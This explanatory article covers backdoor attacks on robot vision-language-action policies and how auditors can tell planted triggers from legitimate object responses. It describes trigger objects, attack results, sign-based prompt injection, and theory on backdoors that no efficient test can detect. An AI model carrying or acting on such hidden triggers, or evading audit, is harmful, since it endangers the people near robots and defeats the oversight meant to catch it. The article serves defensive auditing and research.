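# Telling Legitimate Context Sensitivity from Planted Triggers in Robot Policies

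## Robots that respond to objects, and backdoors triggered by objects

A robot policy is the software that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Engineers traditionally built it from separate modules for finding objects in a camera image, planning a path and driving the motors. General-purpose robots increasingly run on a single trained network instead. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes this shift. Such a network, called an embodied policy, often takes a spoken or written instruction along with sensor data. The most prominent type today is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and returns movements. Engineers make a VLA by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, and training it further on robot demonstrations.

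A good policy responds to objects. An arm carrying a tray should slow down when a person steps close to it and steer around a glass in its path. These are contextual responses, changes in behaviour that an object causes and that the task, safety or the operator's rules justify. But someone with access to a policy's training can also add a backdoor for their own reasons. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains or writes into a model and that appears only when a chosen condition, called the planted trigger, holds. For robots, the trigger is usually a physical object. In both cases the robot behaves differently when the object is present, and an auditor has to determine which case they are looking at.

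### From image to movement and back

The VLA $\pi_0$, from Physical Intelligence, illustrates this cycle. At each step, the model receives an observation $o_t$, made up of two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's current joint angles. It returns a chunk $A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+49}]$ of fifty future actions in order (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *$\pi_0$*). Because more than one chunk can be correct, the network models a probability distribution $p(A_t \mid o_t)$ and draws a sample from it by refining random noise into a sequence of movements over ten steps.

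The robot then carries out the first part of the chunk without using new images. Robots that take fifty actions a second execute 25 of them and request a new chunk after half a second; two slower arms execute 16 and request one after 0.8 seconds. By then the arm has moved, and perhaps a soup tin has moved with it, so the new images show a scene that the policy has partly changed. The cycle repeats until the robot succeeds, fails or runs out of time, and one complete run is called a rollout. Later models keep this arrangement. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a successor that still produces chunks at fifty actions a second, but first writes out the current sub-task in words and then generates actions based on them.

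This timing matters when attributing a movement to an object. Li, Yin and colleagues call the stretch between two observations a visual blind spot, because an object that enters the scene during it cannot affect the robot until the next image. Any response to the object, proper or planted, may therefore start half a second or more late. An object that stays in view appears in every new observation and can influence the robot throughout the rollout. Since each chunk changes the scene that the next one depends on, a small early difference can grow into a large one.

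A photograph of a cat has one right label for an image classifier, but a robot told to put a tin of soup in a basket can do so correctly in many ways. It can approach from the left or the right, grip the tin high or low, and pause on the way. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues point out in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (2025) that robot demonstrations therefore contain no ground-truth trajectory in the usual sense, and they use the human demonstrator's path as a substitute. A departure from that path is weak evidence of a backdoor. A robot may also depart from it to avoid a glass, and a policy like $\pi_0$ that samples its actions will vary its path even when nothing in the scene has changed.

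### Simulated tasks and the basic measures

Most experiments on robot backdoors use LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks with written instructions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study how robots keep learning new tasks over time, and they supply fifty human demonstrations for each task. Attack researchers generally use forty of the tasks, in four suites of ten. In the Spatial tasks, the robot must tell which of two identical bowls is meant by its position alone. Each Object task involves a different item, the Goal tasks keep the objects and layout the same but change the robot's goal, and the Long tasks take more steps.

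A LIBERO task counts as complete when certain conditions hold in the simulator, for instance that the soup is in the basket. This is a reasonable way to score tasks with many correct trajectories, but an auditor can't learn from the score how the arm moved. An arm that brushes past a glass on its way to the basket gets the same score as one that stays well clear of it.

The clean success rate is the share of rollouts without the trigger in which the policy completes its task. The attack success rate is the share of triggered rollouts that end with the attacker's intended result. Together they give the usual formal account of a backdoor, which Zhou and colleagues state as a pair of conditions. In a slightly simplified form:

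$$\Pr[\text{task fails} \mid \text{no trigger}] \le \sigma \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr[\text{attacker's result} \mid \text{trigger}] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the highest error rate the attacker will tolerate in ordinary use, and $\gamma$ is the lowest attack success rate the attacker will accept. Acceptance tests without the trigger measure only the ordinary error rate, which the attacker has deliberately kept low.

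A detector's detection rate is the share of triggered rollouts that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of trigger-free rollouts that it flags. Judging a detector requires both rates. For example, a detector that flagged every unfamiliar object would catch any trigger new to the robot, but it would also stop the robot for harmless objects such as a new mug.

### The box with the toxic label

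Zhou and colleagues tested their goal-oriented backdoor attack, GoBA, in LIBERO. The trigger is a box of toxic material with a toxic warning label in the middle. Whatever the instruction, the backdoored robot is supposed to pick up this box and set it down on the right-hand side of the work surface. In examples on the project page, the arm is told to put alphabet soup in a basket or to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and it moves the box instead.

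Someone who watched such a rollout without knowing its history might well approve, because the robot removes poison that is next to food. Zhou and colleagues do not suggest this reading; they treat the box as a trigger and the movement as an attack. But the scene is consistent with it, and an operator could sensibly want a kitchen robot to behave this way. The instructed task failed in at least 97.5% of triggered rollouts in every suite, which counts against the benign reading, since one would expect a robot that had cleared away a hazard to go back for the soup. This evidence is not decisive, because a kitchen might have a rule that work stops when poison turns up near food.

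The poisoned demonstrations, which are recordings of the unwanted behaviour, made up 10% of the training data. Zhou and colleagues tried the attack on $\pi_0$ and on OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with seven billion parameters that produces actions one token at a time, as a language model produces text. The table gives their results in percent, with clean success shown for both an ordinary model and the backdoored one.

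| LIBERO suite | $\pi_0$: clean success, ordinary → backdoored | $\pi_0$: box moved as intended | OpenVLA: clean success, ordinary → backdoored | OpenVLA: box moved as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 85.2 → 87.3 | 97.9 | 53.7 → 58.9 | 59.6 |
| Goal | 95.8 → 95.5 | 97.0 | 79.2 → 80.5 | 53.0 |
| Object | 98.8 → 99.1 | 98.1 | 88.4 → 92.9 | 63.1 |
| Spatial | 96.8 → 97.5 | 95.1 | 84.7 → 86.0 | 57.9 |

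On average, the robot completed the backdoor goal in 97.0% of triggered rollouts with $\pi_0$ and 58.4% with OpenVLA. Clean success fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. The backdoored OpenVLA had higher clean success than the version without the backdoor in all four suites, so a buyer comparing them on that measure alone would have chosen the backdoored one.

The attack success rate depends on the robot's dexterity as well as the strength of the backdoor, and limited dexterity mostly explains the lower figure for OpenVLA. Zhou and colleagues sort triggered rollouts into three levels. At the lowest, the gripper touches nothing. At the middle level, the arm tries for the box but fails to lift it or to put it in the right place. At the top level, it finishes the job. On OpenVLA, another 37% of rollouts reached only the middle level, so the arm went for the box about 96% of the time but often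 failed to complete the move. Further tests, which varied the type, packaging, size and number of trigger objects, support this explanation. When the trigger was a knife, which is hard to grasp, the robot tried and failed in 59.0% of rollouts and succeeded in only 25.6%.

It also depends heavily on what a paper counts as the intended result. For attacks that only aim to disrupt a task, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *AttackVLA*, a benchmark of attacks on VLAs, use one minus the task success rate. That is simple, but it credits the attacker with every ordinary failure: the unmodified OpenVLA in the table fails 46% of the Long tasks with no trigger anywhere. *BadVLA* (2025), an earlier study of VLA backdoors, corrects for this with a formula that compares the backdoored policy with a clean baseline:

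$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{SR_{w}}{\widehat{SR}_{w}}\right)\cdot\frac{SR_{w/o}}{\widehat{SR}_{w/o}}\right)$$

$SR_w$ and $SR_{w/o}$ are the success rates in rollouts with and without the trigger, and hats mark the clean baseline. The first factor is the share of the baseline's success that disappears when the trigger is present. The second factor lowers the score if the backdoor has damaged performance without the trigger.

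The BadVLA formula gives 99.6% for GoBA on OpenVLA. For the same attack on the same model, the plain failure rate is 98.9%, and the robot moved the box to its place in 58.4% of rollouts. An auditor who reads that an attack "succeeds" 99% of the time should find out whether the robot did what the attacker wanted or only failed to do what the user wanted.

### What has served as a trigger

Attackers can use many triggers besides the toxic box. *BadVLA* used a block of pixels added to the camera image, a red mug and a red stick. When any of these was present, OpenVLA moved incoherently, and its task success in LIBERO fell from above 93% to between 0 and 5%. A robot moving this way looks broken, so nobody would mistake its behavior for a legitimate response to the object.

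Other attacks leave the robot competent. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a red circle in the camera image or a small blue cube to make the gripper open and drop whatever it was carrying. In simulation, purely visual triggers opened the gripper within 0.05 seconds of appearing, the threshold for a successful attack, at least 98% of the time. In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues used a popcorn container in the scene together with the word "magic" in the instruction to make the robot carry out a different task from the one requested. They repeated this benchmark attack on a real arm, with a blue cube in place of the popcorn. Instead of putting a cup on a plate, the arm picked up a piece of fried chicken and put it in a rubbish bin or on the plate, depending on which of two backdoors the model contained. The attack worked in half of the real-world trials.

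Household objects can also redirect agents that plan in larger steps. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated agents in which a vision-language model looks at the scene and chooses the next step from a fixed list of high-level actions, such as picking something up. If an agent told to clean the room saw a knife, it would pick it up and place it on the sofa. Attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time, and the malicious plans averaged nine steps. Here too, most of the behaviour could pass for good service, because a cleaning robot ought to pick up a stray knife and only the destination is wrong in this case.

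A trigger can be an object's state rather than its presence. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a cup standing upside down. With the inverted cup in view, a backdoored $\pi_0$ either locked into a fixed pose or drifted slightly off course and missed its grasp, depending on the version of the attack. In the paper's robustness test on the Goal suite, the robot worked almost normally when the cup was upright or on its side, with failures near 10%. An auditor who tested this policy only with an upright cup and with no cup would therefore have cleared it. *FlowHijack* also used background objects as triggers, and it lists a person wearing a watch or a plaid shirt as a possible trigger. That example is awkward because robots should respond to people.

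Some attacks need no trigger object in the scene. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the arm's starting pose as the trigger, which reaches the model through the joint angles. When the arm started from the chosen pose, the robot failed, for example by missing the target bin or dropping the object midway. The attack worked more than 90% of the time across five models and five tasks on a real arm. Two rollouts of such a policy can have the same table, objects and instructions and still end differently because the arm started in a different pose.

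*STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) uses ground contact as the trigger. The robot is a simulated four-legged Unitree Go1 whose planner, a vision-language model, receives information about the pressure on each foot and chooses where to walk next. After the robot had crossed a dense patch of small stones or low spikes, the planner began to choose points that led toward a blue cylinder, which stood in for a person. In tests on stored cases rather than complete walks, it did so for 76.25% of the true triggers. It behaved normally in 92.50% of cases where the unusual pressure came from something else, such as a bump against a wall, and in 98.75% of cases with no unusual contact. A legged robot has good reason to slow down or choose its steps more carefully on rough ground, so the sign of the backdoor is the direction in which it then walks. Checking the camera images for suspicious objects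 would miss the cause.

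## Why a planted trigger cannot be recognised from its form alone

When a robot arm leaves the soup and moves a box with a toxic label, an auditor can ask three separate questions, about effect, appropriateness and origin: did the box change what the arm did, is moving the box the right thing for this robot to do, and did someone train the response in on purpose? People often confuse them because the word "backdoor" seems to imply an answer to all three.

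Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Repeated runs with and without the box can show whether it changes the robot's behaviour. Whether the behaviour is appropriate depends on a standard. For example, nobody can say whether a robot should stop for a marker without knowing what the marker means in that building. Tracing the behaviour's origin requires finding out who added which demonstrations to the training data, and why. Once an auditor knows that an object changes the behaviour, there are four possible combinations of answers to the other two questions.

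| | Planted | Not planted |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | The arm stops when a striped marker stands on the bench, because the operator added demonstrations of stopping for it. | The arm slows down near a hand, because the people who recorded the demonstrations slowed down near hands. |
| Inappropriate | The gripper drops its load when a small blue cube comes into view, because an attacker altered the training data. | The arm reaches for any red mug whatever the instruction, because a red mug was the target in most of the demonstrations. |

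The striped marker shows that a planted response need not be malicious. Stopping at the marker is a backdoor by definition, but it is also a contextual response because the operator's rules justify it. An auditor who reports only that the policy contains a backdoor is right about how the behaviour got there but will alarm people needlessly. The same stop would be a real problem if the supplier had trained it in and told nobody, because anyone with striped tape could then halt the robot. The question of origin therefore includes who knew about the response and who approved it.

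The red mug is a natural trigger, an object that changes behaviour inappropriately although nobody planted it. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports natural triggers in cleanly trained models that work with program code, too. A policy that an attacker had trained to reach for red mugs could produce the same video as one whose demonstrations happened to contain too many of them, so examining the mug more closely would not show whether the trigger was planted.

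### A trigger is one more feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this difficulty is general. They work with image classifiers, and they define a feature as any function

$$\phi : \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$$

that returns 1 if an input has some property and 0 if it does not. "Contains cat ears" is a feature, and so is "has a red square in the corner". Every trigger therefore corresponds to a feature, namely the function that returns 1 exactly when the trigger is present. A learning algorithm receives images and labels with no record of who supplied them, and it will use either feature if that helps to predict the labels.

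Defenders usually think of poisoned examples as outliers in otherwise good data. Robust statistics has methods with guarantees for finding such outliers, but they depend on knowing how the good data is distributed, for instance that it is roughly Gaussian. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images. A small group of images that share an unusual property might be an attacker's work, or it might be one of the many rare things that photographs contain. The examples can't show which it is without an assumption about the data or the attack.

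Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrated this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They rendered pictures of hats and pasted them on to some of the cats. Every label stayed correct because the images still showed cats. A classifier trained on these images was then more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when they added a hat to it. The hats worked as a trigger, but each poisoned image was fairly plausible and correctly labelled, so it is hard to say on what grounds a detector should have rejected it.

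In another example, they left the training data unchanged. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small ball to a photograph of something else can make an ordinary classifier answer "tennis ball". They argue that the ball would count as a backdoor trigger by most definitions. This example is less convincing than the hats, because the altered photograph does contain a tennis ball and the answer is partly right. They also cite an earlier finding that antlers push classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, towards "deer" even when the picture shows something else. In that case the answer is wrong, and nobody planted the link between antlers and deer.

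The argument concerns only a trigger's origin. Its effect, and whether that effect is appropriate, can still be tested. If a classifier calls a dog in a hat a cat, anyone with labelled pictures of dogs in hats can discover the mistake, but they cannot tell from the hat whether someone planted that response.

### What existing defences assume

If every defence must make assumptions, it matters which ones it makes. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences into four families by their assumptions, and each family has a way of failing.

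Some detection methods assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal representations. These methods catch many attacks, but an attacker who knows about them can design poisoned examples whose representations overlap with those of clean ones. They are also harder to apply to robots, because clean scenes with a person in them may form a separate group simply because the robot should act differently around people.

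Others make assumptions about the trigger itself, for example that it changes the image only slightly. The hat breaks this assumption, as do most of the triggers researchers have used on robots, such as a toxic box, a popcorn container or the arm's starting pose.

One can also make an assumption about behaviour, namely that poisoned examples do not improve the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Attacks that keep every label correct can get around this assumption. The toxic box also fits it poorly, since OpenVLA did slightly better on its ordinary tasks after Zhou and colleagues poisoned it.

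Finally, a defender can assume that the clean data contain enough common features for the model to do well without the rare ones. The defender can then build a classifier whose answers do not depend on any small set of training examples, and certify that no attack below a certain size will succeed. But real models need rare features to generalise well, so certifying against more than a small number of poisoned examples reduces accuracy. A robot's training data, for example, probably include few demonstrations with a child's hand near the gripper, and a policy that disregarded them would be dangerous.

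Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, and they use this assumption to find poisoned examples. They reason that if another feature had a stronger effect, it would make a better trigger. In a robot policy, though, the strongest feature might well be the presence of a person, since a policy that properly stops whenever someone comes close has learned a very strong response.

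### What theory says about general detectors

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, turn the need for assumptions into a theorem. They allow the detector more than a real auditor would have: all the training data, and exact knowledge of how clean data are distributed. The detector must say whether someone poisoned the data, and it must work for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that differ substantially. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for any detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number is finite but large, the detector needs at least roughly

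$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

training examples. Here $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible examples, $\alpha$ is the error probability that the defender will accept, and $\beta$ sets how far the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the bound comes to about ten examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. For ImageNet it exceeds $10^{181252}$.

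Because this is a worst-case result, it does not rule out detectors for particular attacks on particular data, which Pichler and colleagues acknowledge exist. They also observe that researchers test almost all defences only on backdoored models, and so never report how often a defence wrongly flags a clean one. This error rate matters a great deal for a robot, which should have many legitimate responses to objects.

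Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a different task, spotting the trigger at the moment when it appears, and describe it as a game. The attacker picks a function $f$ that gives a yes-or-no answer to every input. Chance then picks a trigger $x^*$, and the attacker produces a second function $f^*$ that satisfies

$$\Pr_{x}[f^*(x) \neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$$

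The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must tell which.

The defender can succeed only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose everything after seeing the trigger, they could start with a function that already responded specially to it, remove that response, and present the result as the altered version. Suppose one policy stops for a striped marker and another ignores it. Someone may have added the stop to the first policy or removed it from the second, and the defender cannot tell which by comparing the two.

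With a random trigger and unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. With realistic computing power, defence is still possible for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently, but under cryptographic assumptions it is impossible for the much broader class of all polynomial-size circuits. The positive results do not transfer directly to robots, because a robot's attacker chooses the trigger and may, for example, pick a knife because kitchens have knives.

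### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography provides a stronger result. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few insignificant details.

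In their definition, honest training returns a classifier $h$, while dishonest training returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a key. The key turns any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ for which $\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$, where the two possible answers are $1$ and $-1$. The backdoor is undetectable if every test $T$ that runs in a practical amount of time (formally, polynomial time) satisfies

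$$\left|\Pr[T(h)=1]-\Pr[T(\tilde{h})=1]\right| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

In other words, the test gives almost the same verdicts on honest and dishonest models.

They prove this in two settings. In one, the tester can only feed inputs to the model and read its answers. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, as modern cryptography assumes, any classifier can carry a backdoor that this tester cannot detect. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ.

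In the other setting, the tester also has the training data and every weight in the network. The proof here covers certain networks with one hidden layer that use random features. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers. To tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, a tester would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable, including the lattice problems used in quantum-resistant encryption. If they are right, no general test can certify that a model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor.

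The theorems do not show that ordinary poisoning is undetectable, because they concern a trainer who controls the training process or the finished model, whereas a poisoner only contributes data. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably not meet their definition, because existing statistical methods can detect its traces inside a network. A later paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), takes its title from this distinction.

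The physical triggers in robot studies so far do not meet the definition of an undetectable backdoor, which requires inputs that nobody can find without the key. Anyone can put a red mug in front of a robot. An auditor may not think to try a mug, or may place it the wrong way up, but no mathematical barrier prevents the discovery. An attacker could in principle use an object as hard to guess as a cryptographic key, but none of these studies has done so.

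The theory also covers few of the networks that robots use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to some deep networks, but all of them have a random first layer that stays frozen during training. A VLA's first layer comes from a trained vision-language model, so it is not random.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

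A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs people cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method grew out of an older trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose that a program $P$ should add and subtract numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

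$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)$$

The random number cancels because $(x+u)+(y-u)=x+y$. The user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly correct. A fault at one pair of numbers has little effect, since the procedure rarely uses that pair.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to cases where the defender can assume that the correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain Boolean functions, such as shallow decision trees. The suspect model need only be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of samples. The defender has to assume something about the correct answers because, as they show, removing a backdoor by querying the model is in general no easier than learning a new model from scratch.

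Robot tasks lack the structure that makes this work. Arithmetic has a rule that links one sum to many others, but nobody knows how to work out the right way to move past a glass from the right movements in several random kitchens. The comparison with washing hands also fails, because a robot must keep some of its rare responses. A cleaned policy could be accurate on average and yet no longer stop for the striped marker.

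Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a simpler remedy. The defender adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers, which neutralises any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. But a mug changes a camera image a great deal, and noise heavy enough to hide it would probably also hide a glass or a hand.

### What a robot's purpose adds

Unlike an image dataset, which comes with little besides labels, a robot has a written purpose, moves according to known physics and usually receives an instruction. An auditor can base assumptions about proper behaviour on all three. These assumptions have an advantage over assumptions about what a trigger looks like, because they still apply when no one has seen the trigger before.

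A written statement of the robot's purpose most directly helps reviewers judge whether a response is appropriate. A kitchen robot should steer around glasses and stop for people, and its operator can write this down before anyone tests the policy. No sensible operator would include freezing at the sight of an upside-down cup, so that response needs an explanation whether or not someone planted it.

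Physics limits what a proper response can look like. An arm should detour around a glass in its path but not around one at the far end of the table. The distance it should keep from a person depends on its speed and how quickly it can stop. If the arm freezes when a cup is well out of reach, collision avoidance cannot be the reason. An object that neither blocks nor touches anything can influence the robot only through the robot's sensors, so any change it causes must come from how the policy uses the sensor data.

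A response that ignores the user's instruction is improper only if the robot's purpose gives no reason for it. For example, a robot should stop for a person whatever the user has asked it to do. The backdoored policy also moved the toxic box whatever the user had asked for, which looks suspicious because most objects should matter only in some tasks.

These assumptions don't always hold. If a kitchen has no rule about poison near food, we can't tell from its written purpose whether moving the box was right. An attacker can also read the rules and choose a harmful response that follows them or looks like an ordinary failure, such as the missed grasps in *FlowHijack*.

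A purpose, a stopping distance and an instruction do not show who added a demonstration to the training data. Some behaviours are unlikely to be accidental. For example, ordinary training data is very unlikely to teach an agent to put knives on the sofa, as the one in *BEAT* did. A dropped load is much weaker evidence of intent, because poor demonstrations could cause it as easily as an attacker could. Even in the knife case, an auditor who has only the policy cannot tell whether an outsider planted the behaviour or the operator's own staff added it as a test and forgot to remove it.

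## Deciding which objects should change behaviour, and measuring what clean policies do

An auditor can judge a response against the robot's purpose, the laws of physics and the user's instruction, but only after someone has turned these into expectations about particular objects. That should happen before the first test, because afterwards people can find a reason for almost any movement, even in the toxic box attack.

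The auditor also needs to know how policies behave when nobody has tampered with them, because even these policies react to mugs, wallpaper and camera angles that should not affect them. Some of these reactions look very much like a backdoor.

### Writing the response table

A response table lists objects, the change of behaviour each should cause, and the tolerance. The operator and the people responsible for safety on site should write it with the auditor. The policy's supplier can comment but should not make the final decision, because a supplier who had planted a response could add a row to excuse it. Here is part of a table, with example figures, for an arm that packs groceries in a canteen kitchen.

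| Object and condition | Change it should cause | Tolerance | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup tin, when the user asks for soup | Arm reaches for the tin wherever it stands | Any secure grip | Task |
| Soup tin, when the user asks for something else | None | Ordinary variation | None |
| Requested item missing | Arm waits and reports the problem | No grasp at the empty spot | Task |
| Glass in the arm's path | Detour | At least 5 cm clearance, then back to the task | Obstacle |
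| Glass outside the arm's path | None | Ordinary variation | None |
| Person within the safety distance | Arm slows or stops | Resumes when the person has left | Risk assessment |
| Hot pan | Grip by the handle | No contact with the pan itself | Safety |
| Striped marker on the bench | Arm stops | Until staff remove the marker | Operator's rule |
| Toxic label near food | Arm stops and calls a member of staff | No contact with the container | Operator's rule |
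| Anything else, in any position or state | None | Ordinary variation | None |

"Ordinary variation" is how much the arm's path differs between runs when nothing in the scene has changed. The auditor has to measure it for each policy.

Task objects need several rows because whether they matter depends on the instruction. One row covers a missing item because clean policies fail that case. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a bottle of salad dressing off the table and told the robot to fetch it. The arm closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood.

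The last row covers objects nobody thought of, so most planted triggers would show up there. It includes an object's state because a cup may be harmless upright and a trigger upside down. Attackers have also used the arm's starting pose and the feel of the ground as triggers, so the full table should also have rows for conditions that are not objects.

### What safety standards and benchmarks supply

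Existing safety standards already do much of this work for people and machinery. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot itself and now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few. The second part covers the installation around the robot and stresses risk assessment, according to The Robot Report. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that this part also deals explicitly with the parts a robot handles, its intended use and its safeguards, which the 2011 edition only implied. A risk assessment of this kind is the natural source for the safety rows of a response table. ANSI, the American standards institute, also lists new cybersecurity requirements where they bear on robot safety, and these would seem to cover a tampered policy.

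The revision takes in material on robots that share a workspace with people, which used to stand in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. That specification gives a formula for the distance at which a robot must start to react. Without its allowances for measurement error and for reaching past a sensor, the formula is

$$d = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + b$$

Here $v_h$ is the speed at which the person approaches and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. The system takes time $t_r$ to react and $t_s$ to stop, and the robot travels a distance $b$ while braking. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, and the arm takes 0.2 seconds and 5 cm to stop. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the formula gives a distance of 0.58 metres. If the reaction time is 0.5 seconds because the system has to wait for the policy's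 next chunk of actions, the distance grows to 1.42 metres.

Delays like this are one reason engineers usually use a separate safety controller, with its own sensors, to stop the robot. An auditor should find out which component slows the robot down. If the controller does it, the policy may never have learned to slow down near people. Tests of the complete robot won't reveal this, but simulated tests can leave the controller out.

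Semantic safety concerns harms that depend on what things are and what they are for. For example, ISO 10218 does not specify what a robot should do about poison beside soup. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark in which each item describes a situation and gives an instruction. Some parts also include an image of the scene. A vision-language model judges whether the instruction is desirable in that situation, and the score measures agreement with human judgements. In some runs the model also receives a "constitution", a written set of rules such as Asimov's three laws. Google DeepMind later released an extended version of the benchmark that includes video.

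Anyone writing a response table has to choose between specific and universal rules. The ASIMOV paper also examines this choice. "Keep poison away from food" covers drain cleaner as well as the box, but it leaves more to interpretation than a rule about one container. An auditor can use the benchmark's format to find missing rows, by showing kitchen staff a photograph of the worktop with an object added and asking whether the robot should still carry out its instruction.

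However, a high ASIMOV score is weak evidence of how an arm will move. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) told simulated robots to pick up a hot pan, or a mug to hand to someone. When the policies lifted the object, they gripped a suitable part only about half the time. Adding "by the handle" to the instruction made little difference. A policy may therefore fail the hot-pan row without having a planted trigger.

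### Testing whether a reason explains the response

A robot can match a row of the table by accident, and people can offer reasons for responses that the table doesn't cover. Five tests help check whether a proposed reason explains what the robot does. Each includes a prediction of what should happen when the auditor changes the scene. The toxic box is a good example because there is a plausible reason for the robot's response to it.

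If an object changes what a policy does, there should be a reason that connects the object with the action. An arm that moves the box of poison to keep it away from food should leave the box where it is when there is no food on the table, and otherwise put it down away from the food. The backdoored policy learned to put the box on the right-hand side of the work surface, so the auditor can test it by placing the basket of groceries there. If the arm still puts the poison down beside the groceries, it is not moving the box to protect the food.

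Objects with the same function should have the same effect. Drain cleaner and rat poison are as dangerous near soup as the contents of the box, so a robot that clears away hazards should respond to all three. If it responds only to the box, hazard avoidance doesn't explain its behaviour. A response to all three is weaker evidence for that explanation, because the vision-language model inside a VLA may already associate different warning labels, and a backdoor trained on one label could then respond to the others.

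The policy's reaction should not depend on details unrelated to the reason for it. The box could be blue or brown, or stand a little further to the left, and still hold poison. An unmarked box of the same size and colour should cause no reaction. It helps to change the label and the box separately, since otherwise a policy that responds to the box itself will appear to respond to the label.

A policy's reaction should be proportionate to the reason for it. Dealing with a box for a few seconds does not justify abandoning the soup, as the backdoored policies almost always did. Tests can also vary the object's distance. A robot avoiding contamination should react more to a box touching the soup than to one at the far end of the bench, just as it should slow down more for a person at arm's length than for one by the door.

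Finally, an object should override the user's instruction only where the rules allow it. The example table lets a toxic label interrupt any task, but only so that the arm can stop and call someone, so picking up the box breaks that rule. If a different operator wanted robots to clear poison away, the same movement would pass this test, although it could still fail the others.

None of these results would show who put the response there. Clean policies also fail the tests about function and irrelevant details, often badly, so an auditor who treated every failure as a sign of tampering would accuse many honest suppliers.

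### Signs that a robot reads

Markers and signs need stricter rows than other objects because people use them to give orders. A robot built on a vision-language model may be able to read "Wet floor" or "Do not use this oven" without special training, and an operator may want it to obey. But if it obeys signs, anyone who can print one can give it orders. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used misleading signs to redirect vision-language models that controlled drones and cars, including a real robotic vehicle. The attack worked without a backdoor because the models followed text that their users had not written.

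An auditor can test whether a robot is reading a sign or has a planted response to the sign's appearance. "No entry" and "Do not enter" should have the same effect in any typeface, and a sign with the same colours and shape but meaningless text should have no effect. A robot that passes is probably reading the sign. It may still be unsafe, because the auditor cannot tell from this test whether the person who put up the sign had the authority to do so.

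To limit the damage, the response table should specify which signs count, where they count and what they may make the robot do. A sensible default is to let signs slow or stop the robot but never give it a new task. A prankster could then delay the kitchen's work but could not make the arm fetch a knife. Stopping can also cause harm, for example if the arm is holding a hot pan over someone's hands, so the row should also specify how to stop.

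### How clean policies learn the wrong cues

Researchers knew that robots learn misleading cues long before they worried about backdoors in VLAs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a person. The camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian who made the driver brake. On the road it fails to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. Covering the dashboard would make the network drive better, even though it would have less information.

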